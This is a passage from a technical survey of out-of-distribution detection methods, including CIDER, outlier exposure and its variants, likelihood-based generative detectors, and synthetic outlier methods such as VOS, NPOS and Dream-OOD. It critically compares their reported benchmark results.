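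None of these gains over CIDER was measured under a fully shared protocol. The results for DHE, APEX and PID come only from their developers. The APEX and PID results are also not independent of each other, because the two papers share authors and baseline figures.

Kasarla and colleagues come closest to a common test. They used public test sets, one detection score and the networks released with CIDER and PALM, so a badly retrained baseline cannot explain their result, but the networks were trained with different procedures. Their results also favour PALM over CIDER, though the far-OOD gap is 1.6 points of AUROC instead of five. The two comparisons use different test sets and possibly different detection scores. CIDER's results in the APEX and PID tables nearly match its published nearest-neighbour figures, while APEX and PID use Mahalanobis distance.

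Absolute results can differ greatly between papers, as they do for CIDER on ImageNet-100. In Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning test, average FPR95 was 37.5% for CIDER, 33.9% for PALM and 32.4% for APEX. Ming and colleagues had reported less than 8% for CIDER, using a smaller network and OOD images from the same four sources.

### Does compactness help or hurt?

CIDER and its successors assume that ID images should gather tightly around their prototypes. The extreme case is neural collapse, which researchers first observed in ordinary classifiers trained long after they had stopped making errors on the training set. *MahaVar* gives its formal definition, in which the two conditions on the features are

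$$\Sigma_W\to 0,\qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}\quad(c\ne c')$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes and $\mu_G$ is the mean of all the features. The features of each class shrink to a single point, and the class means end up equally far from the overall mean and evenly spread around it. The last layer's weights line up with the class means, so the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

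Ray (2026) argues in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that pulling each class's features together harms detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which penalises the distance between an image's features and its class centre. The detector was a small network, trained on noise and real house-number images, that combined a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the entropy of the softmax. Average AUROC over house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and noise was 93.66% with centre loss and 94.83% without it. Classification accuracy was slightly higher with centre loss, at 93.4% compared with 93.1%.

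The version without centre loss was run with only one random seed. Five runs with centre loss averaged 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best result of 94.48%. The single run without it beat the best of these by less than half a point. This suggests that centre loss may lower the score, but doesn't establish it. The house-number images probably don't explain the difference, since leaving them out of the detector's training changed the average by only 0.1 points.

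Ray suggests that tight classes reduce the space between them and make the covariance matrix unreliable. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Ray's own measurements, which show that centre loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. Mahalanobis distance is relative to the spread within classes, so tighter classes should make OOD images look farther away, unless training also pulls those images towards the class centres.

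*MahaVar* uses collapse differently. It leaves the network unchanged and adds the variance of the distances to all the classes to the Mahalanobis++ score:

$$S(x)=-\min_c D_c(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c[D_c(x)]$$

An ID image close to one class mean and far from all the others has a high variance. The fully collapsed case shows what the extra term detects. Suppose the class means have length one and add up to zero, and the score uses ordinary squared distance. For a feature vector *z* of length one, the variance is then

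$$\mathrm{Var}_c\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2=\frac{4}{C-1}\lVert Pz\rVert^2$$

where *P* projects *z* onto the space that the class means span. With ten classes, an ID image exactly on its class mean has a variance of 0.44, and an OOD image at right angles to every class mean has a variance of zero. But a fox exactly midway between cat and dog lies in the same space as the class means, so its variance is also 0.44. The added term does nothing for the example that motivated CIDER, and the detector has to rely on the distance to the nearest class.

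The term still helps in practice. Under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, with publicly available networks, it raised average AUROC from 82.75% to 83.80% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.75% to 88.64% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the gain was about 1.2 points for two networks with at least 1,024 features, but only 0.3 for a vision transformer with 768. The smaller gain fits the theory, because 768 dimensions are too few to spread a thousand class means evenly. The main tables include only post-hoc methods, so they do not compare the score with CIDER.

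The two findings do not contradict each other. *MahaVar* measures a structure that ordinary training has already produced, while Ray adds centre loss, which changes the features of both ID and OOD images. In *MahaVar*'s theory, tighter classes guarantee a higher variance for ID images, but the theory takes the positions of the OOD images as given. If centre loss draws those images into the space of the class means, *MahaVar*'s added term loses its signal. One could check this by training several networks with and without centre loss and measuring $\lVert Pz\rVert^2$ for the same OOD images in each.

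Ray's result also says little about CIDER. Centre loss only pulls images inwards, whereas CIDER differs from SupCon mainly in moving the classes apart.

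## How does training on real outliers work, and when does it help?

CIDER and its successors train only on ID images. Outlier exposure (OE) also shows the network real outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from a finished classifier and fine-tune it on two streams of images at once: the labelled ID images, and a large, varied collection of auxiliary outliers that need no labels. The loss is

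$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class *k* and *C* is the number of classes. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/C$. The weight $\beta$ is 0.5 for images, a value that hardly affects accuracy. At test time the detector still uses the MSP.

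Suppose the auxiliary set contains the fox from the MSP example, with logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes, and an MSP of 0.66. The outlier term is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, minus the average logit, or 4.42 − 0.70 = 3.72. Its gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k-1/C$, which is 0.56 for dog, 0.14 for cat and −0.09 for each of the others. Gradient descent lowers the dog logit most, lowers the cat logit less and raises the other eight slightly. If training brings the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, the term falls to 2.37, close to its minimum of 2.30, and the MSP drops to 0.22.

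Ten epochs of this fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after Hendrycks and colleagues removed all images that also appear in CIFAR. AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2% with Tiny ImageNet as the ID data and other ImageNet classes as outliers.

### What the variants change

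The uniform target controls only the softmax probabilities. Adding ten to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by ten, so a detector that uses the energy score needs a different loss. The energy-margin variant penalises only ID images whose energy score falls below one fixed value and outliers whose score exceeds a second, lower value.

MixOE changes the images. As *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets out, it blends an ID image with an outlier pixel by pixel:

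$$\tilde x=\lambda x_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}$$

The target is blended in the same proportion as the image. For an image that is 60% dog and 40% mountain, the target probability is 0.64 for dog and 0.04 for each other class. Confidence should then fall gradually as images get further from the ID data.

Other variants look for more informative outliers, because the network learns little from an outlier if it already assigns equal probabilities to all classes. POEM uses posterior sampling to find outliers near the boundary with the ID data, and DivOE alters outliers adversarially. However, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest OOD images but became slightly worse on noise.

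Forcing every outlier to a uniform prediction can also shrink the differences that separate ID from OOD inputs, so *AOE* (2026) divides the network's own logits by a learned temperature and uses the softened probabilities as the target. At a temperature of 4, the fox's original logits would give targets of 0.21 for dog, 0.16 for cat and 0.08 for each other class, so the network could still give the fox a higher probability for dog than for truck.

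A more direct option is to add an output for "none of these". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) does this in its evaluation of detectors on plant diseases. It trains a sixth output on known outliers and treats the result as a kind of upper bound when the OOD distribution is known in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues found that such a reject class detects unseen outliers less effectively than OE with ordinary class outputs.

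*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several variants under the same set-up. The CIFAR-10 experiments used outliers from Tiny ImageNet, and the ImageNet experiments used outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a much larger set of ImageNet classes. All values are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
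|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 52.21 | 90.61 | 75.23 | 76.67 |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 19.56 | 95.90 | 49.54 | 88.14 |
| OE | 13.76 | 97.53 | 61.94 | 81.58 |
| Energy margin | 18.15 | 90.90 | 66.94 | 79.93 |
| MixOE | 13.57 | 97.47 | 70.12 | 78.85 |
| POEM | 17.81 | 90.96 | 67.81 | 79.36 |
| DivOE | 11.66 | 97.82 | 60.12 | 81.96 |

Only DivOE clearly improved on plain OE, lowering FPR95 by only about two points. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ beat all five outlier methods without using any outliers. The network it used classified 68.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74% to 76% for the fine-tuned networks.

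### Does the network learn what is unfamiliar, or only the outliers it saw?

The loss itself gives a partial answer. If the network were flexible enough to minimise the loss separately for every input, its prediction would be

$$p_k(x)=\frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(k\mid x)+\beta\,q_{\text{aux}}(x)/C}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,q_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

where $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{aux}}$ are the densities of the ID images and the auxiliary outliers, and $P(k\mid x)$ is the true class probability. With $\beta=0.5$ and ten classes, an image that could only be a dog gets an MSP of 0.70 if it is equally common in both sets. The MSP is 0.96 if the image is ten times as common among the ID images and 0.25 if it is ten times as common among the outliers.

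The score therefore measures how typical an image is of one collection relative to the other. In regions of image space where neither collection has any images, the loss does not constrain the prediction, which depends on how the network extrapolates.

Extrapolation from training outliers to other kinds can work well. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC on small icons, including emojis, rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with web pictures as outliers, AUROC on one kind of random noise rose from 79.9% to 99.8%. Neither auxiliary set was chosen to resemble those test images.

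In the reverse experiment, the outliers were images with added noise. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD images. One visible feature is enough to separate such outliers from the ID data, so the network does not have to learn anything else about the ID classes. Varied photographs differ from the ID images in many ways, so such a shortcut is less useful.

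Variety also matters more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, but fifty only to 85.3%. Using just 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images barely reduced performance. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly improved on the MSP baseline.

Large web collections provide varied outliers, but they also contain images of ID classes. Training on an unlabelled dog image as an outlier makes a CIFAR-10 classifier less confident about dogs. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that training on such a mixture also makes the network rely on superficial differences between datasets instead of differences in content.

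Their method, PSA, sorts the collection using the energy score and two thresholds. It adds high-scoring images to the ID data under their predicted class, treats low-scoring images as outliers, and leaves the rest out of training. Because the sorting depends on the network's current scores and predictions, an image of a fox that already scores like a typical dog would enter the training set with the label "dog".

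### What happened at larger scale

Wang, Vaze and Han provide the broadest test of OE in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. On CIFAR-10, OE was the best training method by a wide margin. With the MSP score, OE using 300,000 random web images raised average AUROC over six OOD sets to 98.57%, from 93.41% with ordinary training.

They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on three fine-grained datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft types. The OOD images came from held-out classes, which they divided into easy and hard. The outliers were either scenes from Places or photographs from YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr images. The table gives AUROC for the easy and hard classes, with the largest logit as the score.

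| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.28 / 75.05 | 88.29 / 79.33 | 94.03 / 82.24 | 90.65 / 82.55 |
| OE with Places | 82.42 / 75.58 | 79.16 / 73.83 | 91.02 / 78.69 | 88.38 / 79.19 |
| OE with YFCC-15M | 79.37 / 72.55 | 75.19 / 70.28 | 84.03 / 71.34 | 74.20 / 66.63 |

On ImageNet, OE with Places still gave a small gain, but on birds, cars and aircraft, both outlier sets clearly made detection worse. Training on street photographs can teach a network that streets are not birds, but it does little to help the network detect an unfamiliar species of sparrow. *BootOOD* (2025) raises the same concern about near-OOD data, where even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions the classifier has to make.

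OE also scored lower than ordinary training on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on drawings of ImageNet classes. All of those images show ID classes, so the lower scores are not evidence that OE is worse at detecting new classes.

The choice of outliers also mattered on CIFAR-10. Replacing the random images with YFCC-15M raised AUROC on Places365 from 97.3% to 99.6% but lowered it on a resized version of LSUN from 98.5% to 94.4%, slightly below the 94.9% from ordinary training. When Wang, Vaze and Han trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as OOD data, AUROC was 91.8% without outliers, 96.3% with the random images and 90.2% with YFCC-15M.

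The random images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR. They therefore resemble CIFAR images in resolution and processing, so a network can only tell them apart by their content. Shrunken Flickr photographs may be recognisable from their processing alone, and learning to recognise that processing would not help a network detect held-out CIFAR classes.

Wang, Vaze and Han also measured how far each OOD test set lay from the auxiliary outliers in feature space, and found that AUROC fell as this distance grew. This correlation could reflect differences in difficulty between the test sets. The YFCC-15M experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the outliers and kept the test sets the same. *GAFD-CC* (2025) describes the problem as a bias towards the kinds of OOD data seen in training. The emoji and noise results show that the bias is not absolute, but OE's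 scores on CIFAR-10 are near-perfect partly because the outliers happened to resemble the test images.

### Combining outliers with distance scores

A detector can use both outliers and distances. The simplest way to combine them is to modify the relative Mahalanobis distance by fitting its second Gaussian to outliers instead of to all the ID data. The score then measures whether an input lies closer to the ID data than to the outliers, and the network needs no retraining.

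PSA uses outliers to shape the embeddings. It adds a SupCon loss that treats all the outliers as one extra class. This gives the training outliers a clear target, but a new kind of OOD image may not be embedded near a class made up of streets, food and furniture.

Shen and colleagues give the outliers more room. Their method, RecOE, learns two sets of directions in feature space, one that describes the ID features well and one that describes the outlier features well. It scales a new image's features to length one, subtracts the mean of the ID or outlier features to get $\hat z_j$, and measures how much of the vector each set of directions misses:

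$$E_j(x)=\lVert \hat z_j-U_jU_j^{\top}\hat z_j\rVert^2,\qquad S(x)=E_{\text{aux}}(x)-E_{\text{in}}(x)$$

The columns of $U_j$ are the learned directions, which are at right angles to one another. An image with an error of 0.2 for the ID directions and 0.7 for the outlier directions gets a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which suggests that it is ID. Training lowers each group's error for its own directions and raises its error for the other group's directions, up to a fixed margin. Training also updates the encoder, so the features adapt to the score.

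RecOE reduced FPR95 to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet, compared with 13.8% and 61.9% for plain OE. Most of its advantage over pure distance methods depends on changing the encoder. With the encoder frozen, RecOE had an FPR95 of 46.8% and an AUROC of 88.2% on ImageNet, barely better than the 49.5% and 88.1% of Mahalanobis++ on the same network. Fine-tuning also raised the classifier's accuracy by seven points, and the main comparison doesn't include a network fine-tuned the same way without outliers, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the outliers themselves.

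The improvement came mainly from near-OOD data, where RecOE's FPR95 was 41.2%, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD data, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better, at 27.9% against 31.5%. Near-OOD gains this large are a reason to check whether the training outliers overlap with the test classes. For example, the held-out ImageNet classes that Wang, Vaze and Han used come from ImageNet-21K-P, which also supplied RecOE's outliers.

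### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

Shen and colleagues also tested the methods with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. Neither method performed better on both measures.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 85.78 | 69.17 | 77.26 |
| RecOE | 80.78 | 63.57 | 78.90 |

At the FPR95 threshold, RecOE rejects about 36% of OOD images and OE about 31%. Every rejected image scores below at least 95% of ID images, so it adds almost the maximum amount to AUROC. Subtracting that contribution shows that the OOD images each detector accepts score, on average, below about 81% of ID images with OE but only about 71% with RecOE. RecOE therefore misses fewer OOD images, but it gives the ones it misses scores closer to those of typical ID images.

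The figures also imply that OE catches more OOD images at some thresholds that keep fewer than 95% of ID images. An engineer might therefore prefer OE if rejecting more ID images is acceptable, but would choose RecOE if 95% must be kept. At the 95% threshold, both methods accept more than 60% of the OOD images, so neither is very useful there. Shen and colleagues take the result as a sign that RecOE does not depend on a very diverse outlier set, but its AUROC is five points lower than OE's, which weakens that conclusion.

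### How much outlier data is enough?

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, varied the number of outliers for a distance score on text. A language model computes an embedding for each token, a word or part of a word. Earlier detectors average these embeddings and apply the Mahalanobis distance, which can hide a few unusual tokens. AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise. It works without outliers, but can also train on them with the loss

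$$L=\frac{1}{N+N'}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{ID}}d^2-\beta\sum_{\text{aux}}\log\bigl(1-e^{-d^2}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *d* is the learned distance from the ID data, *N* and *N′* are the numbers of ID texts and outliers, and $\beta$ is again a weight. Outliers that are already far away have little influence. An outlier with a squared distance of 3 adds only 0.05 to the second sum, while one with a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.35. The language model itself stays frozen.

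The first test used a model that summarises BBC news, with general web text as outliers. AUROC rose steadily as the number of outliers increased from zero to 10,000. Average FPR95 over four OOD sets, measured on the embeddings of the input text, fell from 4.67% to 0.11%. Almost all of the improvement was on news from other publishers. FPR95 dropped from 12.88% to 0.05% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while it was zero for forum posts and casual dialogues even without outliers. General web text includes a lot of news, so these outliers probably resembled the difficult test articles.

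The benefits were less consistent on English-to-French translation. The outliers came from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. The table shows results for five of the eight OOD sets and the average over all eight, again for the input text.

| OOD text | FPR95, no outliers | FPR95, outliers | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.07 | 11.63 | 78.49 | 97.98 |
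| News, 2014 | 95.10 | 63.15 | 56.44 | 89.91 |
| Subtitles | 66.35 | 29.25 | 87.39 | 95.41 |
| Medical | 61.55 | 79.79 | 80.16 | 81.28 |
| Law | 89.19 | 95.91 | 63.23 | 60.30 |
| Average of eight | 75.25 | 49.40 | 74.81 | 88.31 |

Training on outliers improved the average considerably but made FPR95 18 points worse on medical text and nearly seven points worse on legal text. The drop in AUROC on legal text is within the variation between runs, but the increases in FPR95 are much larger than that variation. The translation model's training data include many official documents, which are formal and may be closer in style to legal and medical text than ParaCrawl's web pages are. Learning to separate official documents from web pages could therefore make legal text look more like the training data.

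The relative Mahalanobis distance, with its second Gaussian fitted to the outliers, shows the same effect more strongly. On legal text its AUROC was 30.1%, far below chance, while the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 60.5% without outliers. On the summarisation task, switching from the plain distance to the relative one had raised average AUROC from 88.4% to 93.3%.

Even when AP-OOD was trained without outliers, its results depended on them indirectly, because Hofmann and colleagues chose the detector's settings by testing it on held-out auxiliary data. They also warn that a boundary learned from outliers may not suit the OOD inputs that appear later. An engineer could check for this by leaving entire kinds of outliers, such as legal documents, out of training and testing whether training on the remaining outliers improves detection of them.

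## How do generative approaches detect or create outliers?

When no suitable collection of real outliers is available, generative models, which learn to imitate their training data, can be used in two ways. A density model flags test inputs whose estimated probability density is too low, while a synthesis method creates artificial outliers for training. Both approaches are called generative, but only the density model is needed at test time.

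### Likelihood as a detection score

The likelihood of an input is the density that a model assigns to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether likelihood separates ID images from OOD images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained three kinds of density model on CIFAR-10: flows, which turn images into simple noise through invertible steps; variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them; and PixelCNNs, which predict each pixel from the ones before it. All three assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images of dogs, trucks and horses. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore accept house numbers more readily than new images from the CIFAR-10 classes.

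Poor training is not needed to explain this. Let $p$ be the density of the ID data and suppose the model has learned it perfectly. If OOD images follow a density $q$, their average log-likelihood under the model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]=-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the OOD data, which measures how varied they are, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how much the two densities differ. The ID data have an average log-likelihood of $-H(p)$. OOD images therefore score higher on average when $H(p)-H(q)$ exceeds $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which happens when they are much less varied than the ID data but not very different from them. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also notes that the failure is most common when the OOD data are "simpler" than the training set.

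A generative model can assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to ID images even when it models the ID distribution exactly. As an artificial example, suppose the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image were independent Gaussian values with mean 0, and that their variance was 1 in ID images and 0.5 in OOD images. Under the exact ID model, an image's log-likelihood is a constant minus half its squared length. It averages 1,536 below that constant for ID images and 768 below it for OOD images, so every typical OOD image gets a higher likelihood than every typical ID image.

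The most likely image of all would be one with every value at zero, yet ID images are never close to it. They lie in a shell with a squared length of about 3,072, for the same reason that typical ID features lie far from their class mean. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether an input belongs to this "typical set". In the form that *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives, with the sign changed so that a high score means ID, the score is

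$$S(x)=-\left|\log p(x)-\bar L\right|$$

where $\bar L$ is the average log-likelihood of held-out ID images. A likelihood that is too high now counts against an image as much as one that is too low. In the artificial case, the log-likelihoods of ID images have a standard deviation of about 39, while OOD images are 768 away from the ID average, so the test separates them easily.

Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test detected the OOD data in several of the dataset pairs where plain likelihood had failed. But it reduces each image to one number. If half of the 3,072 values in OOD images had a variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, these images would have the same average likelihood as ID images, and the test would accept nearly all the OOD images.

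### Correcting for background and complexity

Other repairs try to remove the part of the likelihood that has little to do with what an image shows. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) traces the failure to background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a handwritten digit. The method trains a second density model on copies of the training images in which random pixels have been replaced. The damage destroys much of the object but leaves the general background statistics, so the second model mainly learns the background. The score is

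$$S(x)=\log p(x)-\log p_0(x)$$

where $p_0$ is the second model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) writes out why this helps. If each model's density is the product of a background part and an object part, and the two models agree about the background, the background cancels.

For example, suppose the background of an ID image contributes −1,000 to the log-likelihood under both models, and its object contributes −300 under the first model and −400 under the second. An OOD image has a simpler background that contributes −500 under both models, and its object contributes −350 under the first and −340 under the second. The OOD image has the higher log-likelihood under the first model (−850 versus −1,300), but the log-likelihood ratio is 100 for the ID image and −10 for the OOD image.

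The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same subtraction to features, and both it and the ratio miss images in which only the background is unusual. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the ratio method adds two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the background equally well.

Its own proposal starts from the observation that density models give simple images high likelihoods. A smooth patch of wall is easy to predict whatever the training set was. An ordinary image compressor measures this simplicity, because simple images produce small files. Again with the sign set so that a high score means ID, the corrected score is

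$$S(x)=\log_2 p(x)+L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed image in bits. Suppose a house number has a log-likelihood of −6,000 and compresses to 8,000 bits, while a CIFAR-10 image has −10,000 and compresses to 14,000. The house number has the higher likelihood but the lower corrected score, 2,000 compared with 4,000.

The corrected score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the second model. A compressor that needs $L(x)$ bits to encode an image implicitly assigns the image a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. The score therefore measures how much better a model of the ID data predicts the image than a general-purpose model does. Other researchers have used a density model trained on a highly diverse set of images for the same purpose.

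Diffusion models, a newer type of generative model, learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. They generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects these models' likelihoods too, especially the part that comes from the steps with little noise. Those steps mostly restore fine detail, and simple images have little of it. The paper corrects for complexity with a ratio, and the resulting detector performed about as well as the best other generative detectors.

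### VOS: the edge of a Gaussian

Synthesis methods avoid these difficulties because they never have to judge a test image by its likelihood. They only need artificial outliers that teach the classifier something useful. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate them as feature vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images. They designed VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) mainly for networks that locate and classify the objects in a photograph, but it also works with ordinary classifiers. It adds four steps to training:

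1. Store the features of the latest 1,000 objects of each class.
2. Fit one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis detector does.
3. Draw 10,000 random feature vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the one with the lowest density.
4. Train the network to distinguish the kept vectors from real features.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L_{\text{out}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\bigl[\log(1+e^{-s(x)})\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\text{synthetic}}\bigl[\log(1+e^{s(v)})\bigr]$$

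where *s* is the output of a small network that takes the energy score as its input. The loss falls as *s* rises for real features and drops for synthetic ones. OE asks for equal class probabilities on outliers, whereas this loss trains a separate yes-or-no decision, and VOS uses *s* as its detection score. The loss takes effect only after two-thirds of training, when the features already separate the classes.

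The synthetic outliers are only slightly farther from their class mean than typical vectors are. With 1,024 features, a typical vector has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,024 from its class mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 vectors has a squared distance of about 1,200, so its distance is about 8% greater. The outliers' directions are random, so few will lie between two particular classes, where a fox would lie according to the CIDER argument.

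To find out what the outliers contribute, Du and colleagues kept the same network and changed the source of the outliers. The ID data covered 20 kinds of everyday objects, and the OOD objects came from COCO, another photo collection.

| Source of the outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69 |
| Features of real objects with added noise | 68.02 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.67 |
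| Random Gaussian noise as features | 85.98 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Real images, with the OE loss | 90.18 |

Using random noise unrelated to the edge of any class as outliers provides 2.3 of the five points that VOS gains over the energy score. The careful placement of outliers accounts for the other 2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across three runs of VOS. Real outliers did better still, although that row also uses a different loss. In the second row, badly placed outliers did worse than none, probably because many still look like real objects and teach the network to reject ID data.

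The form of the loss also mattered. When Du and colleagues treated the outliers as an additional class, FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3%. This agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding for a reject class trained on real outliers.

### NPOS: the neighbourhood of the outermost images

VOS places its outliers badly if the features are not Gaussian. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, replace the Gaussian model with nearest-neighbour distances. Their method, NPOS, works class by class:

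1. Scale the stored features to length one and measure how far each vector is from its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
2. Select the vectors with the largest distances, 200 per class on CIFAR, as the boundary of the class.
3. Draw many candidates from a small Gaussian around each boundary vector, 1,000 in the best setting.
4. Keep the candidate that is farthest from its own *k*-th neighbour.
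5. Train with the same yes-or-no loss as VOS, except that the small network receives the features directly instead of the energy score.

NPOS is as much a distance-based method as a generative one, because it uses Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance twice and replaces cross-entropy with CIDER's compactness loss. When Tao and colleagues train from scratch, the prototypes are moving averages of the embeddings, as in CIDER. One can describe NPOS as CIDER with synthetic outliers in place of the dispersion loss. The detection score is the largest softmax probability over the prototypes. It doesn't use the small network, so the outliers can improve detection only by changing the encoder.

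Tao and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by fine-tuning a CLIP network on 100 ImageNet classes for 20 epochs, using text embeddings of the class names as prototypes.

| Classification loss | Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Start at epoch 20 | 32.68 | 94.62 |
| Prototypes | Gaussian edge, as in VOS | 15.08 | 96.77 |
| Prototypes | NPOS | 5.76 | 98.74 |
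| Cross-entropy | NPOS | 17.94 | 95.75 |

In the first row, the outlier loss was due to start just as training ended, so it probably had no effect. Gaussian outliers account for about two-thirds of the drop in FPR95, and the nearest-neighbour procedure accounts for the rest. But replacing the prototype loss with cross-entropy raised FPR95 by 12 points, more than replacing NPOS outliers with Gaussian ones did, so the embeddings matter at least as much as the way the outliers are made.

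The 5.76% is also a favourable figure, since five repeated runs averaged 7.43%, though this is still far below the 18.26% of VOS. The FPR95 depends on the number of candidates in step 3. It was 19.3% with 600 candidates and 10.6% with 1,400. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS had a lower FPR95 than the version with Gaussian outliers (37.9% compared with 41.3%), but both had an AUROC of 91.2%. NPOS did better there on textures and plants, and worse on both sets of scenes.

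NPOS trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 also did poorly on scenes. Its AUROC on Places365 was 73.7%, nearly the same as CIDER's 73.4% and below MSP's 81.1% in the same comparison. NPOS and CIDER both use a compactness loss but separate classes in different ways, so the compactness loss may explain their poor results on scenes.

*OVOR* (2024), which applies synthetic outliers to networks that learn new classes over time, notes that NPOS can place outliers among the training samples. This can happen because NPOS searches one class at a time, so a point far from every dog sample may lie among the cat samples. When Tao and colleagues measured distances to all classes instead, FPR95 was slightly higher, at 8.0%, but the difference is too small relative to the variation between runs to show which version is better.

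### Dream-OOD: from feature vectors to images

VOS and NPOS create outliers only as embeddings, whereas Dream-OOD, introduced in *Dream the Impossible* (2023), turns outlying embeddings into images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from a text prompt. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) explains that Dream-OOD has to learn an image embedding that the text-to-image model can take as input. Training aligns each image's embedding with the text embedding of its class name, using CIDER's compactness loss with the text embeddings as fixed prototypes.

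The method then samples embeddings from low-density regions of this space. Each one replaces the embedding of the class name in a prompt such as "A picture of a cat", and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the altered prompt. The result may be a cat-like animal that belongs to no known class. A classifier then trains with cross-entropy on the real images and with the yes-or-no loss from VOS on both real and generated images.

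Dream-OOD needs no outlier dataset of its own, but it uses much more information than VOS or NPOS because it relies on Stable Diffusion and its text encoder. These models were trained on collections of captioned images far larger than an outlier dataset, and those collections probably contain many of the objects in the OOD test sets.

On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 40.3%, compared with 46.7% for NPOS in the same table. The two methods differ in both their classification loss and their outliers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of generating images instead of features. A test on object detection suggests that images are not always better. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to repaint objects in training photographs, either from prompts for impossible versions of the class or by adding noise to the embedding of the class name. The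 two versions had an FPR95 of 59.4% and 65.0%, while VOS had about 48% using only feature vectors. Both Dream-Box versions also had a lower AUROC than the energy score without any outliers.

Distances between embeddings do not translate reliably into visible differences between images. With little noise, the repainted objects still looked like the original class, and with a lot of noise they no longer looked like objects. Even at the best setting, some buses still looked like buses and some bottles were not recognisable as anything.

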